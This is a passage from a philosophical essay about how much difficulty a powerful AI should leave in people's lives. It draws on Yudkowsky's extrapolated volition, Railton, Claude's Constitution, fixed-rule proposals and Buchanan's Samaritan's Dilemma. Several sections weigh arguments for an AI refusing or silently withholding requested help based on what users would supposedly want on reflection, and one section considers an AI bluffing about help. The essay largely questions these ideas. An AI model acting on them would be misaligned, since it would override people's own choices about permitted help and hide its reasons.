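The public-input exercises all had to decide whom to include. Huang and colleagues left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because pilot runs with them had produced poor data. OpenAI required its participants to read English. Beltoft and colleagues, who take Denmark as their example, want countries to write constitutions for their own national models. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, prefers a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of both governments and AI companies. A global assembly might suit a decision about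 how fast to develop AI, which affects everyone, but it seems poorly placed to decide more local questions, such as how long a cellist in Aarhus should practise.

A common reply is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This works tolerably well for a mountain rescue service, but less well for an AI that acts the same way everywhere, because such an AI makes every local question a global one. Beltoft and colleagues admit that no founding procedure can authorize itself, because somebody has to choose the participants before there is anyone to ask. They conclude that the people designing the process should be open about their mandate. This openness makes the arbitrariness of the initial choice easier to see and to correct later, though it does not remove it.

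### Members who lose the vote

Someone who wants difficulty set at 90 and gets 30 has a complaint even if the vote was fair. Defenders of democracy usually reply that people who lose on one question win on others. But hard work is seldom popular, so those who want a lot of it may lose every time. People who want less difficulty than the majority can be worse off still, because they can't get help that the majority has told the AI not to give, while those who want more can at least try to add some at home.

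The majority need not be acting paternalistically. Dworkin noticed in 1971 that people may support a restriction because they want it for themselves and can't have it unless it covers everyone. If eighty residents want to keep implants out of their town for this reason, they are binding themselves, and the rule also binds the other twenty. This answers the charge that the majority is meddling in other people's good, though the twenty still have to practise without implants.

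Group-aware consensus would help the twenty by keeping out rules that a minority dislikes, but it can't adopt a rule that only the minority wants. This is often good enough for a chatbot's manners, because a disputed principle can be dropped. The town can't drop the question of difficulty in the same way, because the AI will do some amount of work whatever the town decides. If every proposal fails, the AI's makers or its existing behavior will determine that amount.

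Beltoft and colleagues have a more promising proposal. Their constitution would mark a provision as contested when disagreement survives informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and belongs to a recognizable group. The document would then include the minority's wording beside the main one, with equal standing, and a model could offer the minority's version where it applies. For example, a town could keep implants out of its schools and orchestras but let one district allow them. The written record would also show whether the same group kept losing. In computer simulations, the procedure held up when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the deliberating body acted in good faith. However, simulations are weak evidence of how real citizens would behave, and an outvoted minority can suffer even when everyone acts in good faith.

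### The cost of leaving

Defenders of plural communities answer more simply that the losers can go elsewhere. In the example, the person who wants 90 is 60 away from a community at 30 and would be 10 away from one at 80, so moving would gain him 50. If he would lose more than that by parting from his friends, he stays, and the total of 40 that made splitting look attractive cannot be achieved.

Communities can make it very hard to leave. Hutterite colonies own their property in common, and one in Manitoba expelled members who had joined another church. The expelled members asked for a share of what they had worked for, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused in *Hofer v. Hofer*. Kukathas holds that people who would lose a great deal by leaving are still just as free to leave. That may be a correct use of the word "free", but if members stay because they would otherwise lose everything,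 their staying does not show that they accept the community's rules. Children cannot leave at all, so they have not accepted the rules either.

An AI that could provide a house and an income anywhere would remove much of the material cost of leaving a community, but it could not replace the people left behind. It might also make some moves much easier than others. A tired musician can leave a town that forbids implants, have one fitted and sleep well. Someone raised where the AI does everything may lack the patience to last a week in that town, and a person who already has an implant may not be allowed in. If people mostly move to places where life is easier, the demanding communities will shrink, and this could happen even if many who left would have preferred those communities to last.

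Nozick and Kukathas could reply that a community nobody will stay in has no claim to survive, and that keeping people in by force would be worse than letting the community end. Most people would probably agree. But then some authority that no community can outvote has to guarantee the right to leave. Alexander gives this job to the central government. If an AI did it, every community would depend on a rule about leaving that its members had not made and could not repeal.

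## The case for the AI's judgement of what people would want on reflection

The cellist couldn't ask an AI to keep quiet about the implant without first hearing about it, and a town that voted on implants would leave some residents with a rule they disliked. An AI that understood people well enough might avoid both problems. It could see that the cellist would rather never know about the implant and say nothing, so the cellist would have no temptation to resist. It could also give an implant to a woman who only wanted to play at her daughter's wedding, without her having to win a vote.

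In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should work out the idealized preferences of all humanity and act where those preferences agreed. He wrote the essay for the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to explain what he would do with such an AI if he ever learned to build one safely.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision from their volition, which is what they actually want even if they mistakenly choose something else. For example, Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Although he decides to take box A, his volition is box B, because he chose A only to get the diamond. Handing him box A would be doing what he asked, but it would be odd to call that helping him.

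A friend who knows where the diamond is could advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, or hand him box B. The friend could also secretly move the diamond into box A, or destroy box A with a flamethrower. The last option Yudkowsky lists is to let Fred make his mistake, so that he learns to choose boxes more carefully.

Advice leaves the decision with Fred, the flamethrower takes it away, and the secret switch leaves him believing that he is good at guessing. Letting him fail keeps some difficulty in his life, but it helps him only if he cares more about learning to choose well than about getting this diamond. So an AI that knew Fred wanted the diamond would still have to find out how he wanted to get it.

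### Extrapolating a wish

Fred's mistake is about a fact, so the AI only has to work out what he would want if he knew more. One of Yudkowsky's three further conditions is that people "thought faster", which also covers thinking longer or more intelligently. Someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, then after another week's thought see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

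Another condition is that people were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI would discount the hatred and conclude that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. The remaining condition, that people "had grown up farther together", requires the AI to predict how they would influence one another, because nobody forms their opinions alone.

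In the cellist's case, the AI could discount a false belief about the implant, a hasty decision, or an impatience he dislikes in himself. It could also consider what he would think after years among other musicians.

Yudkowsky describes what can go wrong with such a prediction using three quantities he calls ad hoc, two of which are spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability. The cellist's volition has high spread if he is as likely to end up loving practice as to end up caring only about the music. Muddle is self-contradiction. The cellist would be muddled if he longed for the implant while practising and for practice once he had the implant.

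Distance is how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to that person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree after an explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At long distance, they would find the conclusion incomprehensible. When spread and muddle become too great, a young AI should leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

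### What a better self would want for the actual one

An idealized cellist who knew everything about the cello would have no use for lessons, so what he wants for himself is a poor guide to what the real cellist should do. The philosopher Peter Railton addresses this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines giving a person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination and flawless reasoning about means and ends. Railton then asks what this idealized person, A+, would want A to want if he were to find himself in A's position.

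For example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse and that clear fluids would help. Even knowing how little Lonnie would enjoy the clear fluids, he would want Lonnie to want them. Similarly, a Cellist-Plus would have to consider what to want if he were fifty again, with stiff fingers and a bad evening behind him.

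Railton explains what is good for a person, but his account doesn't entitle anyone to take Lonnie's milk away. A waiter who knew Lonnie was dehydrated could tell him so and still bring the milk he ordered. A+ may also find several sets of wants equally good for A, and then even a perfect adviser would have no reason to insist on one.

The two idealizations might also preserve different amounts of difficulty. Railton's adviser has better knowledge and reasoning, and might tell an impatient man to take the implant because practice would make him miserable. Yudkowsky's AI would give separate weight to the man's wish to be more patient. Many people have similar wishes, so Yudkowsky's version would probably preserve more difficulty.

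In a post comparing extrapolated volition with theories like Railton's, crazy88 and a co-author point out that these theories have to give a clear answer in every case because they define what is good for someone. Extrapolated volition is a method for finding out what is good for someone, so it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. This makes the AI's task easier, but a rough estimate is a better basis for advising people than for refusing them what they ask for.

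### One refusal at three distances

Suppose the cellist asks for the implant after a bad evening, and the AI predicts that on reflection he would want it to refuse.

The gap between what he asks for and what he would want on reflection might be small. He believes he could go on developing his own style after the operation, but the implant would permanently stop his playing from changing. If the AI told him this, he would drop the request, so the AI doesn't need to refuse it.

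In a middle case, where a musician's present wishes are moderately far from what he would want on reflection, he knows all the facts and still wants the implant. Ten more years of playing and a lot of argument with other musicians would convince him that the slow change in what he could hear was the best part of learning. The AI has told him this, and he thinks the idea is sentimental.

In one hypothetical case, a far more developed version of a man would care a great deal that human beings learn physical skills slowly. The reasons would mean nothing to him today, however patiently the AI explained them.

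When what a person would want on reflection is close to what he wants now, an honest conversation can therefore achieve almost everything that acting on his idealized preferences would. Refusing him something makes a difference mainly when the two are further apart and he still disagrees after the conversation. The exception is not telling him about an offer at all. The cellist might readily agree that he would rather never have heard of the implant, but the AI can't ask him without telling him about it. By staying silent, the AI can do something for him that he could not have arranged himself, and this is perhaps the best case for letting it act on his idealized preferences.

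Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard a human friend's argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at predicting what others would want on reflection and too fond of running one another's lives. He does not apply the same limit to a superintelligence. If Fred orders a genie to stop arguing and grant a wish that endangers him, and the genie obeys, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that and shooting Fred.

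Neither of his reasons for restraint between friends would apply to a better predictor with no inclination to meddle, but Mill's point that a person's way of living is best because it is his own would still apply. The genie example gives little support to an AI that refuses the implant, because a request to stop practising scales is very unlike a fatal wish.

### When a refusal becomes steering

The scheme acts more readily on a wish to prevent something than on a wish to bring something about. In Yudkowsky's account, the AI needs less influence to prevent one narrow range of futures than to direct people into one, because prevention leaves the other possibilities open. So a positive instruction should lose its force much faster than a warning as distance, muddle and spread increase.

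He imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one can now understand. This may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Refusing the cellist an implant looks like a "stop", because the AI does nothing and rules out one event. He can still practise, take lessons, or give up and learn the piano. But if there are ten ways he could come to play Bach and the AI refuses to help with nine, it leaves him with only one, just as a command to use it would have. Yudkowsky's standard depends on how narrow a future the AI is steering people into, so the nine refusals together should need far more agreement and certainty than any one of them.

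It also matters how long the refusal lasts. After a month's delay the cellist can still have the implant, but if he gets one that no one can remove, he can never go back to living without it. A delay therefore fits the reasoning behind "stop", much as it fits Dworkin's proposal of waiting periods for irreversible choices. A refusal that lasts thirty years takes up most of his playing life, and he can't get those years back. An AI that did the same with his cooking, his garden and his letters would be steering his life, even if each refusal looked like restraint.

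### What humanity would agree on

An AI following Yudkowsky's plan would look for coherence before it acted, meaning strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with little muddle or spread and no strong opposition. Unlike a majority vote, this takes account of how strongly people feel. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might fail against a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if strengths were simply added, sixty people who each cared with a strength of 1 would total 60, and ten who each cared with a strength of 8 would total 80. People who want demanding lives but are always outvoted would do better under this system, if they still wanted such lives on reflection.

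Where people would still disagree on reflection, the AI should hold back. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, describes an AI with a badly chosen goal that would turn everyone into paperclips. A good AI should prevent this because nearly everyone would want to avoid it, but it should leave pizza toppings alone because people might never agree about them. In a clarification quoted on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky says that when what people would want on reflection could settle in several places, the AI should keep acceptable routes open and not decide for itself.

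The right amount of cello practice seems to be more a matter of personal taste. People differ so much in how much difficulty suits them that humanity's coherent volition might not cover the question, though it would surely cover starvation and childhood leukaemia. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want "emergency first aid" for their civilisation, but would not want an AI to do humanity's work or decide its future. If he is right, much difficulty would remain because people had not agreed that they wanted the AI to remove it.

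But an AI that acts only when people agree still favours one side in a disagreement. If half of humanity wanted it to provide implants that made practice unnecessary and half wanted it not to, it would provide none, and the second half would get their way. People might still agree on something more general, such as that each adult should choose, in which case the AI would leave the decision to individuals.

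### Why start with everyone

Yudkowsky thinks that having the AI follow each person's own volition could be a good eventual outcome but a bad starting point, because the step can't be reversed. An AI that starts from humanity's joint volition can still hand over individual control if it finds that people want it. But if the AI serves each person separately from the start, people have no procedure for together rewriting the terms on which they affect one another, so any mistake the programmers made in those terms would be permanent.

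They would also have to decide permanently who counts as an individual. If the AI started from humanity's collective volition, humanity could later extend that status to chimpanzees. Infants are a harder case because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, and an AI that considered only the infant's own volition might turn it into something else. The AI would ignore the parents' hopes unless something in the infant's volition gave them weight.

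The argument has some force for preserved difficulty. If the AI gave an implant to everyone who asked, it might be impossible to restore a world in which players routinely practise, whereas if it waited for a joint decision, people could still choose either world.

However, people can reverse a collective start only as far as the majority allows. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish even on reflection, they might disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refuses to write in a bill of rights to prevent this because he thinks choosing everyone's rights would amount to taking over the world. He would allow a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and stop the AI, but not to adjust the outcome.

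When a libertarian questioner objected to the coercion this permits, he conceded that if libertarianism is correct, his design is wrong. He prefers it because he is unsure whether libertarianism is correct, and starting with collective control leaves room to find out. That is a good reason only if the majority would eventually hand control to individuals when it should.

Yudkowsky does not think anyone would have to defer to the result of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). "A CEV has no moral authority", he writes, and he would feel no obligation to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. His argument is about how the AI's builders should behave. They have to give it some goal but deserve no larger vote than anyone else, so he proposes, in an attempt "not to be a jerk", that they consult everybody's volition.

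This is a strong reason for the builders not to set the cellist's level of difficulty themselves, but a much weaker reason for the cellist to accept the level the AI works out, since he has consented to it only hypothetically. He might not get an explanation either. Yudkowsky suspects that people would be worse off if the AI argued with them or displayed its reasoning, because they ought to invent their own philosophies. He wants an AI "that will shut up and help". When it declines to help without saying why, the cellist has no reasoning to examine and no one to appeal to.

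### Obsolete in two days

Yudkowsky wrote in May 2004 that the essay should stay reasonably current until late June, but two days later he called it obsolete. He had confused a procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a description of a pleasant world to live in, which would have a small set of background rules. He now thought that the rules about coherence and influence, which make the AI quick to stop and slow to act, belonged to the pleasant world. Including them in the starting procedure might make it too hard for people to agree on a better procedure. Some readers may find these rules reassuring, but their inventor was no longer sure they belonged at the start.

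He later became more cautious about the proposal. Arbital describes it as a goal for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident they can make it pursue complicated goals. On this view, the first such AI should do something more limited that removes the immediate danger, and extrapolated volition might be a suitable goal for the second.

A note with Yudkowsky's initials, added to the Arbital entry in 2023, goes further. It says that the proposal probably wasn't a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt, even if they had a long time to think. Thomas Cederborg had found a flaw in a bargaining method, suggested by Bostrom, that could be used to combine people's volitions. In that method, the alternative to a bargain is that a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose that 99 people in 100 would create a world worth 1 to everyone else, and that one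 would create a hell worth −100. For the others, the lottery is then worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is slightly worse than nothing. They would give up almost anything to avoid it, so 1 per cent of the population could demand the entire future. A different starting point for the bargaining would avoid this, but Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to carry out the plan.

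### Reliance that a person would endorse

AI developers already ask their models to make much smaller judgements of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, says that the model should not encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest. It gives this standard: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection".

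A user may want code without wanting to learn how to write it, for instance, and Claude can just supply it. That changes if the user has said they want to improve their own abilities. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while also showing that it cares about the person having other support. By the same standard, Claude could tell the cellist how to finger a difficult passage, but it might offer a hint first if he had said he wanted to learn to work out fingerings himself.

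Judgements like these mostly stay close to what the user has asked for. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, to avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If Claude declines part of a task, it should say so rather than secretly do worse work, though it need not give its reasons. They also don't treat withholding help as automatically safe, and write that failing to help has downsides in most cases, even when those downsides are worth accepting.

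The standard still leaves Claude room to guess, because it lets Claude act on a reasonable inference that dependence is bad for someone who has never said so. Anthropic, which wrote the standard, also earns money when people use Claude. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude's behaviour may also depart from the document's ideals. But if Claude wrongly decides that the cellist would rather struggle, he can correct it, or ask a teacher or another company's model. He would have nowhere else to ask if a single AI acted on humanity's volition everywhere.

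## The case for fixed rules that no one adjusts case by case

Giving the cellist control of the AI might not solve his problem. Suppose he tells it to make sure he can play a Bach suite well by June. It does very little if he practises hard, but if he skips a fortnight, it finds him a better teacher and strengthens his left hand while he sleeps. Either way he can play the suite by June, so how much he practises makes no difference to the result, even though he gave the order himself. A town council, or an AI working from his idealized preferences, could put him in the same position. People who favour fixed rules think the worst thing about a powerful helper is that it keeps adjusting its help, whoever directs it.

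### Why courts follow precedent

Yudkowsky makes this case in *Free to Optimize* (2009), starting from the principle that courts should follow earlier rulings. He argues that one reason for this principle is that people can make contracts and plans only if they can predict what a court will do. He had previously assumed that judges followed precedent only out of respect for the past. On this account, the law exists to give people predictable surroundings in which they can improve their own futures, not to make the world perfect.

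One reader pointed out that Friedrich Hayek made the argument first. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek compares general laws that people know in advance to laws of nature, because a person can plan around both. Another reader added that a judge whose ruling will bind later judges has a reason to write a good rule instead of favouring the more likeable party. Under such a rule, a kind man who carelessly injures a loathsome one while driving has to pay damages. A third reader complained that a predictable court keeps repeating its mistakes. The complaint is fair, and an AI that kept to fixed rules would also repeat its mistakes.

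Yudkowsky describes help as another agent steering someone's future in roughly the direction that person would steer it. Human helpers steer loosely and leave plenty to do, but a superintelligence could leave almost nothing. He warns that very strong help can cut the link between what people choose and what they get, and that people who trust it completely may feel no pressure to use their own strength. The closest human comparison he can find is a child with a hundred-million-dollar trust fund. Some of these children never become strong but others do, and he thinks genes are part of the reason.

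### Two ways to give money

In his example of the broken link, an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It foresees that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250 and leaves. If it had foreseen that you would do nothing, it would have given you the whole million. Your work therefore made no difference to the total, even though you could say you made 99.975 per cent of the money yourself.

Suppose one AI tops up your earnings to $1,000,000, so you end up with the same total even if you earn nothing. Another gives you $1,000,000 regardless of what you earn. If you earn $999,750, the first AI gives you $250, while the second brings your total to $1,999,750. The second gift is four thousand times as large, yet it determines less of your life because your total still depends on what you earn.

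| You earn | Total if the AI tops you up | Total if the AI gives a flat million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

If you earn *e*, the top-up leaves you with the larger of *e* and $1,000,000, while the flat gift leaves you with *e* + $1,000,000. If you earn less than $1,000,000, an extra dollar of earnings adds nothing to your total under the top-up but adds a full dollar under the flat gift.

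Yudkowsky argues that the AI gave you only $250 because it foresaw that you would work, and that it would have given you more if you were the sort of person who would take the money and stop. This is his answer to the objection that the result seems to depend on you, since you would have only $250 if you stopped working once the AI had gone. He compares the situation to Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in which a predictor decides how much money to put in a box by foreseeing what you will choose. He thinks you should choose as though the prediction depends on your choice.

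But suppose an AI gives you the same $1,000,000 because it wants you to finish with exactly $1,999,750. Yudkowsky agrees that your freedom has shrunk again, although the gift and your work are the same. So whether you steer your own life appears to depend on the details of how the AI reached its decision, which seems a strange thing to care about.

A reader suggested that it would be clearer to ask what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. If you were on track to earn only $500,000, the AI with the exact target would have given you $1,499,750, and the AI with the flat gift would still have given you $1,000,000. Another reader refined the question by asking whether the difference in the final outcomes is in proportion to the difference in what you did. The complaint is then about the AI's policy, and nobody has to inspect its thoughts. You could roughly check the policy by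 comparing how the AI treats people who work different amounts.

Another reader preferred to ask how much you would have made without any AI. You would have made $999,750, so by that measure the top-up hardly affected you. This fairly measures how much the AI helped, but not how much control it had. A different reader's example shows how help and control can differ. Someone secretly rigs a gun to shoot a voter if she votes the wrong way. She happens to vote the right way, so the gun never fires, but she would have died if she had voted otherwise.

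### A helper that cannot refuse

An AI might understand all this and still be unable to hold back. The economist James Buchanan described this problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, in which a helper wants to relieve a person's need but also wants that person to work. Sescon sets out Buchanan's payoffs in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, with the helper's payoff first and each player's outcomes ranked from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst.

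| | Recipient works | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper gives** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Helper refuses** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The helper does better by giving help, whether the recipient works more (4 instead of 2) or less (3 instead of 1). The recipient can see this, and once he is sure of the help, he prefers to work less, which gives him 4 instead of 3. The helper therefore gives help and ends up with 3.

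A helper who could commit to refusing anyone who didn't work would do better. The recipient would then get 3 by working and 1 by not working, so he would work, and the helper would get 4. But if the recipient tested the threat by not working, the helper would get 3 by giving in and 1 by holding firm, so a helper who was free to reconsider would always give in.

In another version of the game, the helper prefers to give money only if the recipient doesn't work. This is close to what the top-up AI does. Sescon finds two stable outcomes, one in which the recipient works without help and one in which he gets help and works less.

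Buchanan thought modern people had become too soft to refuse. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) reports his example of a teacher who raises one complaining student's grade, which is easy but brings more complaints. Fraser Institute's *Ethics and Economics* (2023) uses the example of a hijacked aircraft, whose captain can protect the passengers by giving in, but doing so makes future hijackings more likely. Buchanan's remedy was to fix the limits of the help in advance, for instance by setting an end date, and to have an agent enforce them, because the helper would be tempted to override them. Emily Skarbek's *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* describes an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s, to show how private charities can adopt such rules.

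Stefano Dughera and Alain Marciano conclude in *Altruism and Strategic Courage* (2022) that a kinder helper needs fixed rules more. In their version of Buchanan's model, the more altruistic the helper is, the less likely it is to hold firm. If this carries over to machines, an AI that cares deeply about people and decides case by case will be especially bad at leaving them any difficulty.

However, Marciano (2022), in *Sado-masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, also shows that the dilemma disappears when the helper is altruistic enough, a possibility Buchanan left out. Both sides are then content, and neither could do better without the other doing worse. Marciano explains in a column for ProMarket that Buchanan's helper gets no satisfaction from the gift itself and gives only to change what the recipient does. An AI that simply liked helping would have no reason to stop, and the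 recipient, whose payoff is 4, would have no reason to ask it to.

Buchanan's game explains why a helper might never stop helping, but it doesn't show that the recipient is worse off. Showing that requires Yudkowsky's argument. If people want their own choices to affect how their lives go, a recipient who gets everything he needs may still have lost something he values.

The game also covers only some kinds of help. Sescon argues that the dilemma arises when help replaces effort, not when it makes effort more useful. He imagines a farmer who works four hours a day and is short of food. If the farmer receives just enough food to make up the shortage, he still works four hours, but if he receives more than that, he might work only two. If he has spare land, a tractor and some training might lead him to work eight. In Sescon's data from Philippine households, people who received more gifts and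 remittances generally worked less, but among those who worked hardest, more help was associated with more work. The cellist's lessons are like the tractor and his implant is like the surplus food, so the case for a fixed limit is much stronger for implants than for lessons.

### Why the AI should not bluff

A helper that can't bring itself to refuse could tell people that no help was coming, then help anyway if things went badly. Yudkowsky remarks that this did not work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive chairs of the Federal Reserve. Once a central bank has rescued investors, they expect it to do so again.

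A superintelligence could probably lie more convincingly, but Yudkowsky rejects the bluff even if it would succeed, because people want some things to be true as well as to seem true. A man in love wants the woman to be a real person, not a puppet that fools him completely. Similarly, people want to steer their own lives and not merely believe that they do. The bluff would restore the pressure to work but not the link between work and its results, because anyone who did nothing would still get the million.

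The AI could also alter people so that they kept trying even though they knew help would come. Yudkowsky would rather change people's surroundings first. He does not object to people changing over time, but he thinks altering minds is riskier and should go slowly.

### Rules like gravity

Yudkowsky suggests that the best help an AI could give might be a world with better rules, stable and understandable enough for people to use for their own purposes. He says he has yet to think of a form of help "less poisonous to human beings". He observes that people pray even when there may be nobody to hear them, and that if something like a god existed, they would never stop asking it for things. But nobody prays to gravity to ignore an aeroplane. People know how gravity works and that it has no exceptions, so they learned to build aeroplanes that fly.

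Yudkowsky had already sketched such background rules in his 2004 essay. He thought they should be few, apply to everyone, and leave the details of individual lives alone. People should be able to see how they work and learn them all in a reasonable time. The rules would resemble the behaviour of nature, not legal regulations. Under the present rules, people age, weaken, slowly lose neurons and die, and he would like nearly the opposite.

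*What I Think, If Not Why* describes an imagined AI that would set up better rules and then fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were". When people no longer needed it, it would fold itself up and vanish.

Fixed rules can allow an easy life. An AI could abolish ageing and give everyone a million dollars without adjusting anything for individuals. People can also face different amounts of difficulty under the same rules, as a mountaineer and a gardener do under the same gravity. This partly answers the worry that one level of difficulty can't suit everyone. One reader compared the idea to unemployment benefit, and preferred a set sum for a set number of weeks to an official who decides how much each person deserves or tries to improve the recipients.

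### Emergencies

Fixed rules are hardest to defend when somebody is about to die. Defenders can reply that the rules could require many rescues. One reader wanted an AI to "plug the most important holes", such as illness, accidental death and asteroids, and otherwise leave people to enjoy themselves. Another wanted an easier place where people could rest, because those who find life too painful will despair. A fixed rule could also provide such a place, if anyone could enter and leave at will.

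For the climber in the crevasse, the rule might be that anyone who falls wakes up unhurt at the foot of the mountain. She would survive but lose her progress, and reaching the summit would still depend on her. But the mountain would no longer be dangerous, and the danger matters to some climbers. People will climb differently if they can predict a rescue, and making rescues unpredictable would mean that someone decides about each fall.

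Fixed rules work worse in an emergency that nobody foresaw. If a new disease started killing children and the AI did nothing because no rule covered it, most people would think that monstrous. If it made an exception, people would learn that exceptions were possible and start asking for them. Curing the disease everywhere and announcing that it would do the same with any similar disease would be better than saving one family that begged, but the AI would still have changed the rules because of a particular case. People who favor fixed rules should probably accept this and be strict only about matters like cello practice, where a bad rule does less harm.

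### Rules that are too complicated to learn

The rules people want might be less simple than gravity. One reader of *Free to Optimize* objected that better rules would have to refer to things like accidents and consent, which have no simple physical definition. Applying them, the reader thought, might take so much judgement that people would in effect be living under an alien mind, even if a friendly one. The reply was that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them, and that an AI that understood people could make sure they understood the rules.

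A rule can be simple to state but hard to apply. A ban on implanted skills is short enough for a child to learn, but it is unclear whether it covers a drug that halves the time needed to learn a scale, or a glove that corrects a cellist's hand as he plays. Somebody has to decide, which brings back case-by-case judgement. A cruder ban, on any machine that alters the part of the brain controlling movement, would be easier to apply, but it would also stop a woman who has had a stroke from regaining the use of her hand.

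Human law has the same problem. Yudkowsky thinks modern legal systems fail his test badly because no one can know all the regulations. In the comments on his post, one reader suggested that a person should be able to read the whole law in a month while still getting a full night's sleep every night. Another recalled an old custom, probably Icelandic, of reciting the law aloud before the legislature opened. Someone then tried to fit a tax code on about one page. Others replied that defining income or a charity alone would take many more pages, and that a law precise enough to be unambiguous is too complicated for ordinary people to understand.

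Precedent is a compromise between fixed rules and case-by-case judgment. An AI could decide each unclear case publicly and then treat similar cases alike, so that people could learn from its rulings. Before buying the glove, a cellist could check whether it was allowed. But people can predict human judges partly because judges think much as they do, and an AI's idea of a similar case might be very hard to guess.

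### Who writes the rules

Yudkowsky would leave the background rules to humanity's extrapolated volition. He would not program in his own picture of an AI that steps back, just as he would not program in his individualism. In his 2004 essay, he adds that such rules are guesses, and that including them from the start would make the AI harder to build and mistakes more likely and harder to undo.

The economist Robin Hanson, debating Yudkowsky, thought that building an AI around everyone's combined wishes instead of one's own made less difference than Yudkowsky supposed. A man can love Suzy, Hanson wrote, or love whichever woman a panel of judges selects, but either way the love is his. A favourite way of combining everyone's wishes is likewise a personal preference, and many people would regard an attempt to build it into an AI as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that a man who divides a pie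 into three equal shares is morally better than one who takes it all, though both do what they want. He is right about the pie, but the other two people might still have wanted a say in who divided it.

Hanson's objection exposes a weakness in the comparison with gravity. Nobody chose gravity, so there is no one to resent or persuade. In *Émile* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that depending on other people harms freedom but depending on things does not. A ban on implants would feel to the cellist like a fact of nature only until he remembered that someone had written it. If its author were still around, the cellist could lobby for an exception, as people do with tax deductions. An AI that wrote the ban and then vanished could not grant him one, but it also could not correct its mistakes, and people born later would have to live with them.

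Somebody therefore has to choose the rules, and the candidates are individuals, communities and AI. A single person could hardly write rules for everyone, but a community could vote on them, or an AI could work them out from what people would want on reflection. Fixed rules limit what any of them may do afterwards. A town could decide whether people may have implants but could not rule on one person's case. An AI could use everything it knew about people's better selves to draft the rules, but could not use that knowledge afterwards. Individuals could choose freely within the rules.

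One of Yudkowsky's readers found even that too restrictive, because he wanted to make the fundamental choices himself rather than choose within a scheme an AI had devised. The woman who only wanted to play at her daughter's wedding has the simpler complaint that a rule against implants stops anyone from even considering her reasons. If the decision were hers, she could have the implant, and an AI that knew her well might offer it.

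## People who want help now and would regret it later

A woman who gets an implant so that she can play at her daughter's wedding might be glad of it for the rest of her life. Other people accept help and soon wish they hadn't. For example, a student plans all week to do his own homework, lets an AI do it on Sunday night, and fails the test on Friday. Cases like his are the usual argument against letting each person decide, because he seems to have chosen badly even by his own standards.

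### A plan that fails on the day

Economists often describe such reversals with the beta-delta model of present bias, which David Laibson popularised in 1997. If *u*<sub>0</sub> is the benefit minus the cost that falls now, *u*<sub>1</sub> what falls in the next period, and so on, a person values a course of action at

*u*<sub>0</sub> + β(δ*u*<sub>1</sub> + δ²*u*<sub>2</sub> + …)

Delta is the ordinary discount for waiting one more period. Beta is a further discount on everything that happens later. A person with a beta of 1 has no present bias.

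Suppose the effort of doing an exercise unaided counts as 6 against it for the cellist, and the better playing it brings next month counts as 10 in its favor. His beta is 0.5 and his delta is 1. A week ahead, the effort and the improvement are both in the future, so he halves both, and the plan to practice unaided is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2. On the day, he still halves the improvement but counts the effort in full, so the plan is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1. Letting the AI steady his hand takes no effort and brings no improvement, so it is worth 0, and he takes the help. A month later he lacks the improvement and wishes he had practiced unaided.

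He has learned nothing new in the meantime and wants the same things from the cello as before, so only the timing has changed. With a beta above 0.6, he would have done the exercise.

People put off practice long before AI, but skipping it used to have quick consequences. If the cellist has a rehearsal that evening, he will practise even on the day, because practising counts as −1 to him and the embarrassment of turning up unprepared counts as −2. If the AI also helps him through the rehearsal, he sounds fine anyway and loses his only immediate reason to practise.

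### People who tie their own hands

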